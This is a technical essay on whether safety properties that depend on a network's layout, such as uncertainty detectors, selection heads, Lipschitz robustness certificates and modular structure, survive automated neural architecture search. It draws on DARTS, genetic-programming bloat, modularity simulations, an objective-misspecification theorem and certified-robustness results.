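# Do safety properties that depend on a neural network's architecture survive automated architecture search?

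## How architecture search works, and how a safety property can depend on architecture

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. A program proposes a layout for a network, trains the network, scores the result and uses the score to choose the next layout. Researchers were doing this by the late 1980s, though the subject drew wide attention only around 2017. In most searches the score measures how accurate a network is, sometimes together with the computing resources it needs to run. But some of the properties that make a network safe to rely on also depend on its layout, which the search changes. The question is whether those properties persist when the search selects layouts for something else.

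Suppose a hospital uses a network to classify scans. Its designers added an uncertainty detector, a small extra branch that reads the network's internal features and outputs a number between 0 and 1. When the number is low, the network gives no answer and the scan goes to a radiologist. Later, the hospital's engineers want a faster model, so they give the design to a search that scores only accuracy and speed. The detector uses a little computing time and withholds some answers without correcting any. The search might therefore return a network without the detector, one with the detector still attached but outputting noise, or one in which everything works as before, and the engineers could not tell which from the accuracy figure.

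Architecture search usually optimizes for accuracy and speed. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) surveys practical safety methods for neural networks, and many of its contributors were at car makers and their suppliers. But its chapter on architecture search names only performance and resource use as search objectives.

Until recently, a search also needed specialists to lay out by hand the designs it could try. In 2026, language models took over much of that work. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both the starting network and the alternatives to try, and the results beat published baselines, including expert designs, on 11 of 17 tasks. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent ran about a hundred experiments in a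 row on a network's training script.

### Architecture, weights and the parts of a search

An architecture is the fixed layout of a network's operations and connections. The weights are the numbers inside those operations. An engineer first picks the architecture, which might use layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the next, convolutions that combine only neighboring values, or skip connections that carry a signal around a layer. Training then adjusts the weights to fit the data. Dong, Kedziora and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Deep Learning*, avoid the word "optimize" for weights so that readers do not confuse training with choosing an architecture. Searches commonly retrain the winning design from scratch, so the layout can carry over, but any safe behavior that depended only on the old weights is lost.

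Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divided a search into three parts, and the division has stuck. The search space is the set of architectures that the procedure is able to propose. The search strategy picks the next one to try. The evaluation (they call it performance estimation) puts a number on each candidate. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a later survey, write the whole task in one line:

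$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the search space, $a$ is one architecture in it, and $w^*(a)$ are the weights that training gives $a$. The search objective, the score used to rank candidates, is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$, the network's loss (a measure of its errors) on held-out data. A safety property that doesn't change this loss has no influence on which $a$ wins. For the property to influence the search, designers must add it to the objective, restrict $\mathcal{A}$ to architectures that have it, or impose it as a constraint, which a candidate must meet whatever its score. Such constraints are already used for hardware limits. For example, the system that Jeong and colleagues built can reject networks above a set size.

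Common search spaces contain from a few thousand to more than $10^{20}$ architectures. In the most popular design, the search changes only a small *cell*, and a fixed outer skeleton stacks copies of that cell into a network. The search can therefore remove the hospital's detector if it is part of the cell, but not if it is attached to the skeleton.

Evaluating candidates takes most of the compute in an architecture search. Training every candidate to the end can take thousands of GPU-days, so most searches use a proxy evaluation, a faster substitute such as a short training run, a slice of the data or a smaller model. Proxies usually underestimate accuracy, which does no harm as long as the ranking of candidates stays the same. Elsken and colleagues warn that the ranking can change dramatically when the proxy differs too much from the full evaluation. Proxies are meant to predict accuracy,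 so there is even less reason to trust them for a property that nobody considered when choosing them.

Search strategies differ mainly in how they use past scores. Evolutionary search keeps a population of networks. It copies one, mutates the copy (adds a layer, drops a layer, inserts a skip connection), trains it and adds it to the population. Some versions then remove the oldest member, while others remove the worst. In reinforcement learning, a controller network typically generates an architecture as a sequence of choices and receives the trained network's accuracy as its reward. Differentiable search blends the candidates and uses gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the weights, to choose among them. An AI agent can search by editing code. The agent in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* makes one change to the training script, trains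 for five minutes, keeps the change if the validation score improves and otherwise reverts it. It can change anything in the script, but not the data, the evaluation or the training budget.

### DARTS, step by step

The formulas in differentiable search show exactly where the search keeps or removes a component. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) introduced the method that most later work of this type builds on.

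DARTS searches for a cell. The cell is a small graph whose nodes hold intermediate results and whose edges carry operations, and each node adds up what arrives from the nodes before it:

$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}(x^{(i)})$$

For image networks, each edge has eight candidate operations: four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, the identity (a skip connection) and "zero", which means no connection at all. Picking one operation per edge is a discrete choice, and gradient descent cannot make discrete choices. So DARTS puts all eight, $o_1$ to $o_8$, on every edge at once and mixes them in shares $p_1$ to $p_8$:

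$$\text{mix}(x) = p_1 o_1(x) + \dots + p_8 o_8(x), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1} + \dots + e^{\alpha_8}}$$

The fraction is a softmax. It turns the numbers $\alpha$, one per operation, into positive shares that sum to 1. With three operations and $\alpha$ values of 2, 1 and 0, the shares come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. Choosing an architecture now means adjusting the $\alpha$ values, and the task takes the same two-level form as before, with $\alpha$ in place of $a$:

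$$\min_\alpha \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$$

Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a network to the end for every small change in $\alpha$. DARTS takes a single training step as an approximation. It moves $\alpha$ downhill along

$$\nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha), \, \alpha\big)$$

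where $\xi$ is the size of that one step, then moves the weights downhill on the training loss, and repeats. Setting $\xi$ to zero makes the search faster and the results somewhat worse.

When the search ends, DARTS has to turn the mixture into an ordinary network. For each node inside an image cell, it ranks the incoming operations by their softmax share, keeps the strongest two that come from different earlier nodes, and discards the rest. Liu and colleagues also discard the weights, then stack the surviving cell into a larger network and train it from random weights. Their best cell reached 2.76% error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, after a few GPU-days of search, compared with 2,000 to 3,150 GPU-days for earlier methods.

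In the three-operation example, the operation with a 24% share does real work throughout the search, and then the last step deletes it. A safety-relevant operation would therefore have to be among the strongest on its node; being useful is not enough. (In practice DARTS leans toward skip connections.)

The treatment of "zero" is odder, and I think more telling for safety — no paper on safety could have invented a better example.

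Liu and colleagues leave the "zero" operation out of the final ranking partly because the loss does not determine its share. A larger share only shrinks the signal at a node, and batch normalization, a layer that rescales signals to a standard size, undoes the shrinking. The search can therefore raise or lower that share without affecting the classification, so the designers had to decide by hand how to treat "zero".

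### Three ways in which safety depends on architecture

**A guarantee that holds for any weights.** A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with this property built in, start from the fact that the constants of successive layers multiply. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, whatever the training data, because the construction of the layers keeps their weights within bounds. A certificate follows. With distances measured in the ordinary Euclidean way, no change to the input smaller than

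$$\frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the predicted class, where $F_y(x)$ is the winning score and the other term is the runner-up. A lead of 0.7 with $L = 1$ gives a safe radius of about 0.5. The certificate covers stability only, so a confidently wrong answer stays wrong throughout the radius. And while the layout fixes $L$, the size of the lead still comes from training.

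The proof covers only the layers whose bounds someone has calculated, and a search may add others. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved that with batch normalization between the layers, the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth, even when every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. Their construction takes two almost identical batches of inputs, one rank-deficient (some of its columns are linear combinations of the others) and the other just barely full-rank. Layer after layer, the normalization spreads out the columns of the second batch while the first stays rank-deficient, so a minute difference at the input becomes a large one at the output. The theorem concerns the worst case over weights and does not show that every normalized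 network is unstable. It does mean that bounds on the individual layers can no longer be combined into a bound on the whole network.

Searches make this kind of edit. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the search by Jeong and colleagues inserted instance normalization, a relative of batch normalization, into the network's early stages and replaced modules in the later ones. Test error fell from 45.08% to 38.71%. That network had no certificate, but the same insertion would have invalidated the proof for a network built from 1-Lipschitz layers.

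A **safety module** is a distinct part of a system, put there for a safety purpose. The hospital's detector closely resembles SelectiveNet (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019), an image classifier with an added "selection head". The head computes a number $g(x)$ for each input $x$, and the network answers only if $g(x)$ exceeds 0.5. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. On CIFAR-10, selective risk was 6.79% at full coverage, 0.86% at 80% and 0.32% at 70%. A search that scores plain accuracy measures only the error at full coverage, where the head refuses nothing and so contributes nothing.

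A safety property can be a **statistical tendency**, where some architectures turn out safer than others after training, but no proof guarantees it and no separate part provides it. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard search space in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*. They used adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Among 408 designs with the same number of weights, average accuracy under attack ranged from 21% to 40%. Most of the twenty best designs stacked one convolution after another, and none ran a single convolution straight from the cell's input to its output.

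It is generally hard to tell how much of a network's robustness comes from its layout. *NERO-Net* (2026), a paper on evolving robust image classifiers, notes that studies of the subject often train their networks on attacked images, which makes it harder to separate the effect of layout from that of training. Jung and colleagues used networks that had all been trained in the same ordinary way, so the differences in robustness they found are fairly good evidence that layout matters. To explain these differences, they hypothesize that stacking convolutions helps.

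### Survival in form and survival in function

A safety property survives a search in form if the part or layout it depends on is still present afterwards, and in function if that part or layout still provides the property.

The two come apart easily. SelectiveNet's training loss contains a term that penalizes the network when coverage falls below a target $c$:

$$\lambda \max(0,\, c - \text{coverage})^2$$

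Errors count in the loss only to the extent that the head lets an answer through, and together these terms train the head to select which images to refuse. If a search keeps the head but the final training run uses an ordinary classification loss on the answers alone, no training signal reaches the head's own weights. They stay near their random starting values, so the finished network's head refuses images for no good reason. Even a properly trained head can need adjusting afterwards. When Geifman and El-Yaniv trained one for 75% coverage, it answered 80.17% of the test images, and they used a separate set of images to reset the threshold.

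A safety property can also survive the removal of the component designed to provide it. An ordinary classifier assigns a probability to each class, and it can be set to refuse to answer whenever the highest probability falls below a threshold. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes this as the first method of selective classification, and SelectiveNet as the first deliberate attempt to achieve the same thing by changing the architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, the threshold gave an error of 1.05%, against 0.86% with the selection head. *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) attributes the advantage of such heads to the better classifier that their training produces, rather than to the selection mechanism. If that is right, a search could delete the head with very little loss to the hospital, provided that someone set a threshold.

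The Lipschitz guarantee, by contrast, can be lost when a layer is added. One normalization layer between the original layers is enough to void the proof, even if they are all still in place with their weights properly bounded. Comparing the two layouts would at least reveal the new layer, but it would not show whether the hospital's detector still works. Someone has to test the detector on scans that the new classifier gets wrong and count how many it holds back.

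## What theory predicts for a part that does not raise the score

A search can be expected to remove a part that lowers its score, but it often keeps a part that has no effect on the score. In one well-studied kind of search, these useless parts accumulate by the thousand.

Whether a search keeps a safety module depends first on how the module affects the score. A helpful part raises the score, and a neutral part changes it by less than the search can measure. Other parts lower the score by reducing accuracy or by using time or memory that the search counts. The same part can be neutral in one search and lower the score in another. The hospital's detector, for example, is close to neutral if the search scores only accuracy, but it lowers the score if the search also counts speed. If training the detector happened to improve the features that the classifier uses, the detector would be helpful,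 and the search would tend to keep it for a reason unrelated to safety.

### A costly part

Suppose that removing the hospital's detector raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Measured accuracy also varies from one training run to the next, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Let the standard deviation of that noise be 0.2 points. The search scores one network with the detector and one without. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.2 \approx 0.28$, so the version without the detector wins with probability

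$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.1}{0.28}\right) \approx 0.64$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A 64% chance is not much better than a coin flip, and an engineer looking at the two scores would have little reason to think that the detector cost anything.

Repeated selection compounds the advantage. Take a large population of networks and build each new generation by drawing two at random, scoring both and copying the winner. If a share $q$ of the networks lacks the detector, the share in the next generation is

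$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q) \times 0.64$$

The first term covers pairs in which neither network has the detector, and the second covers pairs in which only one does. While $q$ is small, it grows by about 28% per generation. If networks without the detector start at 1% of the population, they pass 50% after about 19 generations and 99% after about 34.

A search that edits a single network also tends to lose the detector, but by a different process. If an AI agent deletes the detector and keeps the change only when the measured score improves, it keeps the deletion 64% of the time on the first attempt. If it tries up to three times, measuring both versions again each time, the chance that it keeps the deletion rises to 95%. An attempt to put the detector back succeeds only 36% of the time.

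The search is more likely to remove the detector when it measures scores more precisely. If it averages 16 training runs of each version, the version without the detector wins 92% of comparisons. Noise makes the search more likely to keep parts that lower the score, because it hides the drop, and more likely to remove parts that raise it. A part that adds 0.1 points loses a single comparison 36% of the time.

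### A neutral part

Selection cannot act on a part that makes no difference to the score. What happens to the part depends on how often the search's random changes delete it and how often they bring it back. Deletion is usually easier, because one edit can disconnect a detector while building one takes several edits that fit together. Say that in each generation mutation deletes the detector from 5% of the designs that have it and restores it in 0.5% of those that don't. The share $p$ of designs with a detector then follows

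$$p' = 0.95\,p + 0.005\,(1-p)$$

If every design starts with a detector, the share with one falls to half in about 14 generations and to 14% after 50. It settles at $0.005/(0.05+0.005)$, or about 9%, even though losing the detector does not improve any network's score. If the loss and gain rates are swapped, the share settles at 91%. If the search cannot build a detector, the share goes to zero.

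These figures are averages over many runs. In a single run with a small population, the surviving designs often descend from one ancestor, so usually nearly all of them have the detector or nearly none do.

The rule for accepting changes also matters. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018), a review of theory on evolving computer programs, separates algorithms that accept a change if the score does not fall from those that accept it only if the score rises. With exact scores, the stricter rule blocks every neutral deletion, so a detector present at the start stays. But scores in architecture search are noisy. A neutral deletion looks like an improvement about half the time, so even a search with the stricter rule will eventually accept it.

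### Bloat: useless code that accumulates

Genetic programming is the clearest example of a search that does not prune useless parts. It evolves programs built as trees of instructions, mostly by crossover, which replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another. The programs tend to fill up with instructions that do nothing. Researchers call this bloat and have known about it since the field began.

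Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, evolved populations of 500 programs to solve a small logic problem with six inputs and 64 test cases. The score counted only correct answers. In one run, all 500 programs had a perfect score by generation 312, but they kept growing until one hit the limit of a million instructions after 5,355 generations. On average, about 497 instructions per program had any effect on the output. In longer runs of up to 100,000 generations, some programs passed 100 million instructions.

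Why this happens is still disputed. One explanation is that dead code protects a program from crossover. Crossover usually does damage when it changes working code, so when a program has plenty of dead code, more of the changes are harmless and more of its children work. Langdon's counts fit this explanation well. Over 500 generations in a typical run, 99.6% of children differed from their parents only in code beneath a constant (a branch whose output is the same for every input). About 0.4% of those children lost their perfect score, compared with roughly 40% of the few children that crossover changed anywhere else.

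In a dissertation on code growth, Soule found that protection causes some of the growth but is too weak to explain all of it, and attributed the rest to removal bias. Dead code tends to sit in small branches near the tips of the tree, so harmless removals are mostly small, while the branch that crossover inserts can be any size. Surviving children are therefore larger on average than their parents.

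*Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) lists several competing explanations for why programs grow. Useless code may spread because it is attached to useful code. Or programs may drift toward longer versions because there are far more long ways than short ways to write the same program. A third explanation is that crossover does not change the average size but produces many very small programs, which score badly and die out, leaving the larger ones.

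Most of these accounts depend on selection. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites earlier work which found that growth is proportional to selection pressure and that bloat stops when the search ignores the score. Langdon also found that average size drifted up and down at random when selection was switched off. So selecting only for correct answers can cause a search to add useless parts rather than prune them.

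A penalty on size puts neutral parts at a disadvantage. Even the mildest version, one form of what the field calls parsimony pressure, does this by breaking ties in score in favor of the smaller program. A hard limit on size has the same effect once programs reach it, because dead code then takes up room that working code could use. However, *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* notes an earlier finding that removing dead code in every generation made the search perform significantly worse, supposedly because the dead code had been shielding the useful parts.

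How far this carries over to neural networks depends on the search. Many architecture searches leave no room for bloat. In a DARTS cell, each node keeps exactly two incoming operations, so an operation that does nothing takes the place of one that might do something. Searches that score speed or limit size also penalize useless parts. Other searches are less restrictive, and experiments have found redundant operations in networks produced by architecture search. An agent that edits code with no limit on length is even closer to genetic programming.

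Even where bloat occurs, it gives little reason to expect a safety property to survive. Langdon compared programs 100 generations apart and found that the few hundred instructions that affected the score had hardly changed. Almost all the changes were in dead code, which had no effect on the score. A neutral detector also has no effect on the score, so the search can keep its branch but scramble what it computes, leaving a detector that no longer works.

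### Modularity, a property that the score ignores

A network is modular if its units fall into clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between them. Modularity matters for safety because engineers can inspect, replace or freeze a module more easily than part of a network without clear clusters. But a network without modules can score just as well on a fixed task. Simulations of how modularity evolves therefore show what selection does to a layout property that the score does not measure.

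In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel grid. When the goal was always to report whether both halves contained a pattern, the process produced networks without separate modules. When the goal switched every few rounds between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers, so only the final part had to change at each switch. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

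A safety module is usually there from the start, so the more relevant question is what happens to existing modules. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) mentions that in the earlier simulations, a network that started out modular under a constant goal quickly evolved connections that made it less modular and raised its score. Architecture searches also normally have a constant goal.

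The benefit of changing goals is less certain. In *Introduction*, a team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp tried to repeat the neural-network experiment and got non-modular networks whether the goals were fixed or changing, across many mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules. The team did not copy the original selection rule exactly, and it did not try Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, on logic circuits. It suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals might favor a non-modular network tuned to that one switch. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), simulated gene networks facing alternating targets also did not become more modular under any combination of settings. Varying the task during a search would be a weak way to protect a module.

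The evidence for a penalty on connections is better. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used a similar eight-pixel task with a fixed goal. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, 50 times selecting only for correct answers and 50 times also preferring fewer and shorter connections. The preference was weak and applied in only a quarter of selection decisions. They measured modularity with $Q$, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. A higher $Q$ means a more modular network.

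| Median result, unless noted | Correct answers only | With a connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Share of runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "left and right" to "left or right" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "left or right" to "left and right" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues also mapped the best networks they could find at each level of modularity and connection cost. Both modular and non-modular networks achieved perfect scores throughout the map, which helps to explain why selecting for correct answers alone did not produce modules. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found the same pattern for networks whose modules are arranged in levels. Without a connection cost, these networks did not evolve even when the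 task had levels.

In a control experiment, Clune and colleagues made mutations that remove a connection ten times as likely as mutations that add one, the same ratio as in the detector example. This did not reduce the number of connections or make the networks more modular. Presumably many connections were useful, and selection kept them despite the bias. The 9% figure from the neutral-part calculation holds only for parts that are really neutral, and it's easy to be wrong about which parts those are.

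The kind of mutation can matter too. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that when a task has separable parts, mutations that multiply connection strengths by random numbers lead to modular networks, while mutations that add random numbers do not. Multiplication keeps weak connections weak because it barely changes a strength that is close to zero.

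A network searched with a connection cost can become more modular and still lose its safety module. The modules in these simulations recognized patterns, which the score rewarded, and the cost only reduced the connections between them. The hospital's detector consists of extra connections that do not raise the score, so a connection cost penalizes it. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) tested such a penalty in networks that learn to navigate by trial and error. After separate modules had formed, raising the penalty further left the networks using only information about their goal. Beyond a certain strength, performance collapsed.

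A layout property sometimes persists because the search cannot change it. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Dehghani (2026) evolved recurrent networks with random internal connections to predict a chaotic system. The search adjusted five settings, such as the number of units and how densely they connect, but never edited individual connections. The overall pattern of connections, summarized by a mathematical spectrum, barely changed over 60 generations, and the spectrum's center shifted by 0.65%. Dehghani attributes this partly to the design space. Within that pattern, modularity settled into a narrow band and connection cost fell steeply, although the score measured only prediction and did not penalize connections.

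### A theorem about what an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of the pruning claim. Their model has a designer who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and an optimizer whose objective mentions only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The designer's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so a state of the world $s$ is possible only if

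$$C(s) \le 0$$

where $C$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute $i$ also has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot go.

Their first theorem applies to any objective that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute settled above its minimum. Because $C$ is strictly increasing, lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the shared resource. Using that resource to increase an included attribute would raise the objective, so the optimization could not have settled there.

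Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20, and none can fall below zero. An optimizer that maximizes only revenue plus engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero. Its objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the designer's utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

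A second theorem gives the conditions under which the damage has no limit. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one attribute left out of the objective must have a very low minimum. Optimizing any incomplete objective then eventually drives utility below any given level. This is less relevant to the hospital, because the worst the detector can do is catch no errors, which is bad but limited.

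The first theorem does apply to a part that uses computing budget without raising the score, though it assumes the score is measured without noise. The search's objective includes accuracy and speed but not the share of errors that the detector catches, and all three compete for a fixed computing budget. If the search fully optimizes that objective, it removes the detector. But each of the theorem's main assumptions can fail in architecture search.

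The theorem assumes that the attributes share a limited resource, so more of one always leaves less for the others. This does not always hold. A threshold on a classifier's existing probabilities needs almost no computing, so removing it frees almost nothing. Accuracy can also stop improving with extra computing, in which case the computing freed by removing a detector doesn't raise it. And if training with a selection head improves the classifier, as some research on selective classification suggests, the two don't compete.

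**Continuous change.** The proof depends on lowering an attribute by a tiny amount and using the freed resources elsewhere. But architectures change by whole components. Deleting a small detector may free too little computing for even one more convolution, and then the search can't trade the detector for a higher score.

The theorem assumes that the optimizer fully maximizes its objective. A real search tests a small fraction of its search space, scores the candidates with noise, and stops when the budget runs out. A detector that lowers the score can therefore survive by chance because the search ended early, but this becomes less likely as searches become more thorough.

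Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the setup help. If the optimizer must hold every omitted attribute constant, and the objective otherwise matches the designer's utility, any gain in the objective also raises that utility. The designer can also revise the objective as the state changes, always including the attributes that matter most at that point. This works if the optimizer moves slowly compared with the revisions and never sacrifices an omitted attribute without getting something in return.

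Safety penalties and constraints are the practical counterparts in architecture search. The hospital could reject any candidate whose detector catches fewer errors than the original did, or test the detector between rounds and add its performance to the score if it gets worse. A rule that only requires the detector to be present would preserve its structure but would not prevent it from losing its ability to catch errors.

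## Safety properties proved for every network in the search space

Testing the detector in every candidate takes time and can miss failures. For some safety properties, a stronger protection is to build the search space only from networks that provably have the property, regardless of their weights. The search then cannot select a network without the property, whatever its objective rewards.

Nobody can check $10^{20}$ architectures one at a time, so the proof has to use the rules for building them. It must show that every building block has the property for any weights that training can produce, and that every allowed way of combining blocks preserves it. By induction on the number of blocks, the property then holds for networks of any size. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives a general version of this argument that applies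 to anything built from components.

The search also has to stay inside the space. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (2022) defines search spaces with a grammar, a set of rules for expanding a symbol into smaller parts, like the rules for valid code in a programming language. Mutations follow the same rules, so an evolved network can't leave the space. An AI agent that freely rewrites a training script has no such grammar, so engineers have to check each candidate. Some agent-run searches do this for causality, the requirement that a language model not see the words it is predicting.

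Some searches deliberately loosen a built-in property. The search in *Equivariance-aware Architectural Optimization of Neural Networks* (2022) relaxes symmetries during training to try to improve accuracy. One such symmetry is that rotating an image rotates the output to match.

### Lipschitz bounds and skip connections

Lipschitz bounds multiply when one block follows another, so a chain of any length has bound 1 if each of its blocks does. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the bound is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Brau and colleagues describe many layers that pass their free parameters through a fixed formula whose result never stretches a vector, whatever values training gives those parameters. A penalty on stretching in the training loss is weaker, because it pushes the matrix toward the limit without guaranteeing that the matrix meets it.

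The certified radius is the margin (the winning class's lead over the runner-up) divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used this formula to certify image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls and the runner-up's score rises by the same amount. With a margin of 0.5 and $L = 1$, the certified radius is about 0.35.

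The guarantee is lost if the search can also add plain skip connections, which turn a block $f(x)$ into $x + f(x)$. Each $f$ still has a bound of 1, but adding two functions adds their bounds, so the new block can have a constant of $1 + 1 = 2$. This worst case occurs if training makes $f$ the identity, because the block then computes $2x$ and doubles every difference. Ten such blocks in a row can reach a constant of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the same margin of 0.5 then certifies a radius of only about 0.0003. A trained network will usually be much less sensitive than 1,024 suggests, but a certificate can only use a proven bound.

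DARTS would have this problem even if all its operations had bound 1, because its nodes add up their inputs. When each node keeps two inputs, the first node in a cell can have a constant of 2, the next 3, then 5, then 8.

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, replaced the sum with a weighted average:

$$\alpha x + (1 - \alpha) f(x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If the input changes by $d$, the first term changes by $\alpha d$ and the second by at most $(1-\alpha)d$, so their sum changes by at most $d$ and the bound stays at 1. The network can learn $\alpha$ during training, since every value in the range preserves this bound. If all skip connections in a search space take this form, the guarantee holds at any depth.

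Averaging has a drawback. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) notes that halving $x + f(x)$ fails to preserve the size of the gradients that training sends back through the network, and its designs leave out skip connections altogether. Another option is a block designed around its skip connection, such as

$$x - 2W^{\top}\text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

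where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $W$ never stretches a vector. In one dimension, with $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, this is $x$ for negative inputs and $-x$ for positive ones, so its slope is never steeper than 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) builds networks from layers of this kind and shows that they can approximate any function with bound 1 and a single output on a bounded region. The search would have to treat the whole expression as one block, because the proof relies on the same $W$ appearing twice.

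A space like this excludes many popular components. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) lists pooling, batch normalization and attention among the modules that designers of certified networks rarely use, because the bounds on their sensitivity are loose or don't exist. Standard attention, the central operation in most language models, multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its sensitivity can grow without limit as the input grows.

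The code also has to match the proof, because a single faulty block would undermine the guarantee for every network in the space that uses it. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that declared a model robust on 98.42% of a set of test digits, at a radius within which other researchers could find adversarial examples. They also warn that a common shortcut for measuring how much a matrix stretches vectors approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a bound that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonium*, found critical errors in existing implementations of such layers while testing their own library. Rounding can also make the program differ from the proof, though *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) found that accounting for it removed few certificates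 on five of six models.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

A bound of 1 is of little use if the margins are tiny, and ordinary training doesn't optimize for large margins under such a bound. Certified networks therefore need a loss that favors large margins as well as correct answers. A large margin is also of little use without a known bound. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier had a margin of 10.2 on one picture, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with bound 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture.

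*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this kind of network to two billion weights and improved on earlier results at nearly every setting. It reports certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly, with a proof that no change to the image within a given radius would alter the answer.

| LipNeXt network | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
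|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 million weights | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million weights, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 2 billion weights | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

These radii are small. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image alters each number by about two-thirds of one brightness step.

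Certified networks now lose only a modest amount of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they still lose a lot on ImageNet, a larger and harder set of photographs. Ordinary ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) have a median accuracy of about 83%, about 26 points above the certified network. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images but doesn't prove robustness, lowers accuracy by about 8.5 points in the same benchmark. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to limited capacity, which stops networks with a tight bound from learning large margins.

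If a search scored the networks in the table's first two rows only on accuracy, it would pick the one with 256 million weights over the smaller one, and certified accuracy at the wider radius would drop from 45.9% to 43.3%. Both networks have a bound of 1 because the search space guarantees it, but the number of images with a useful certificate still depends on what the search selects for.

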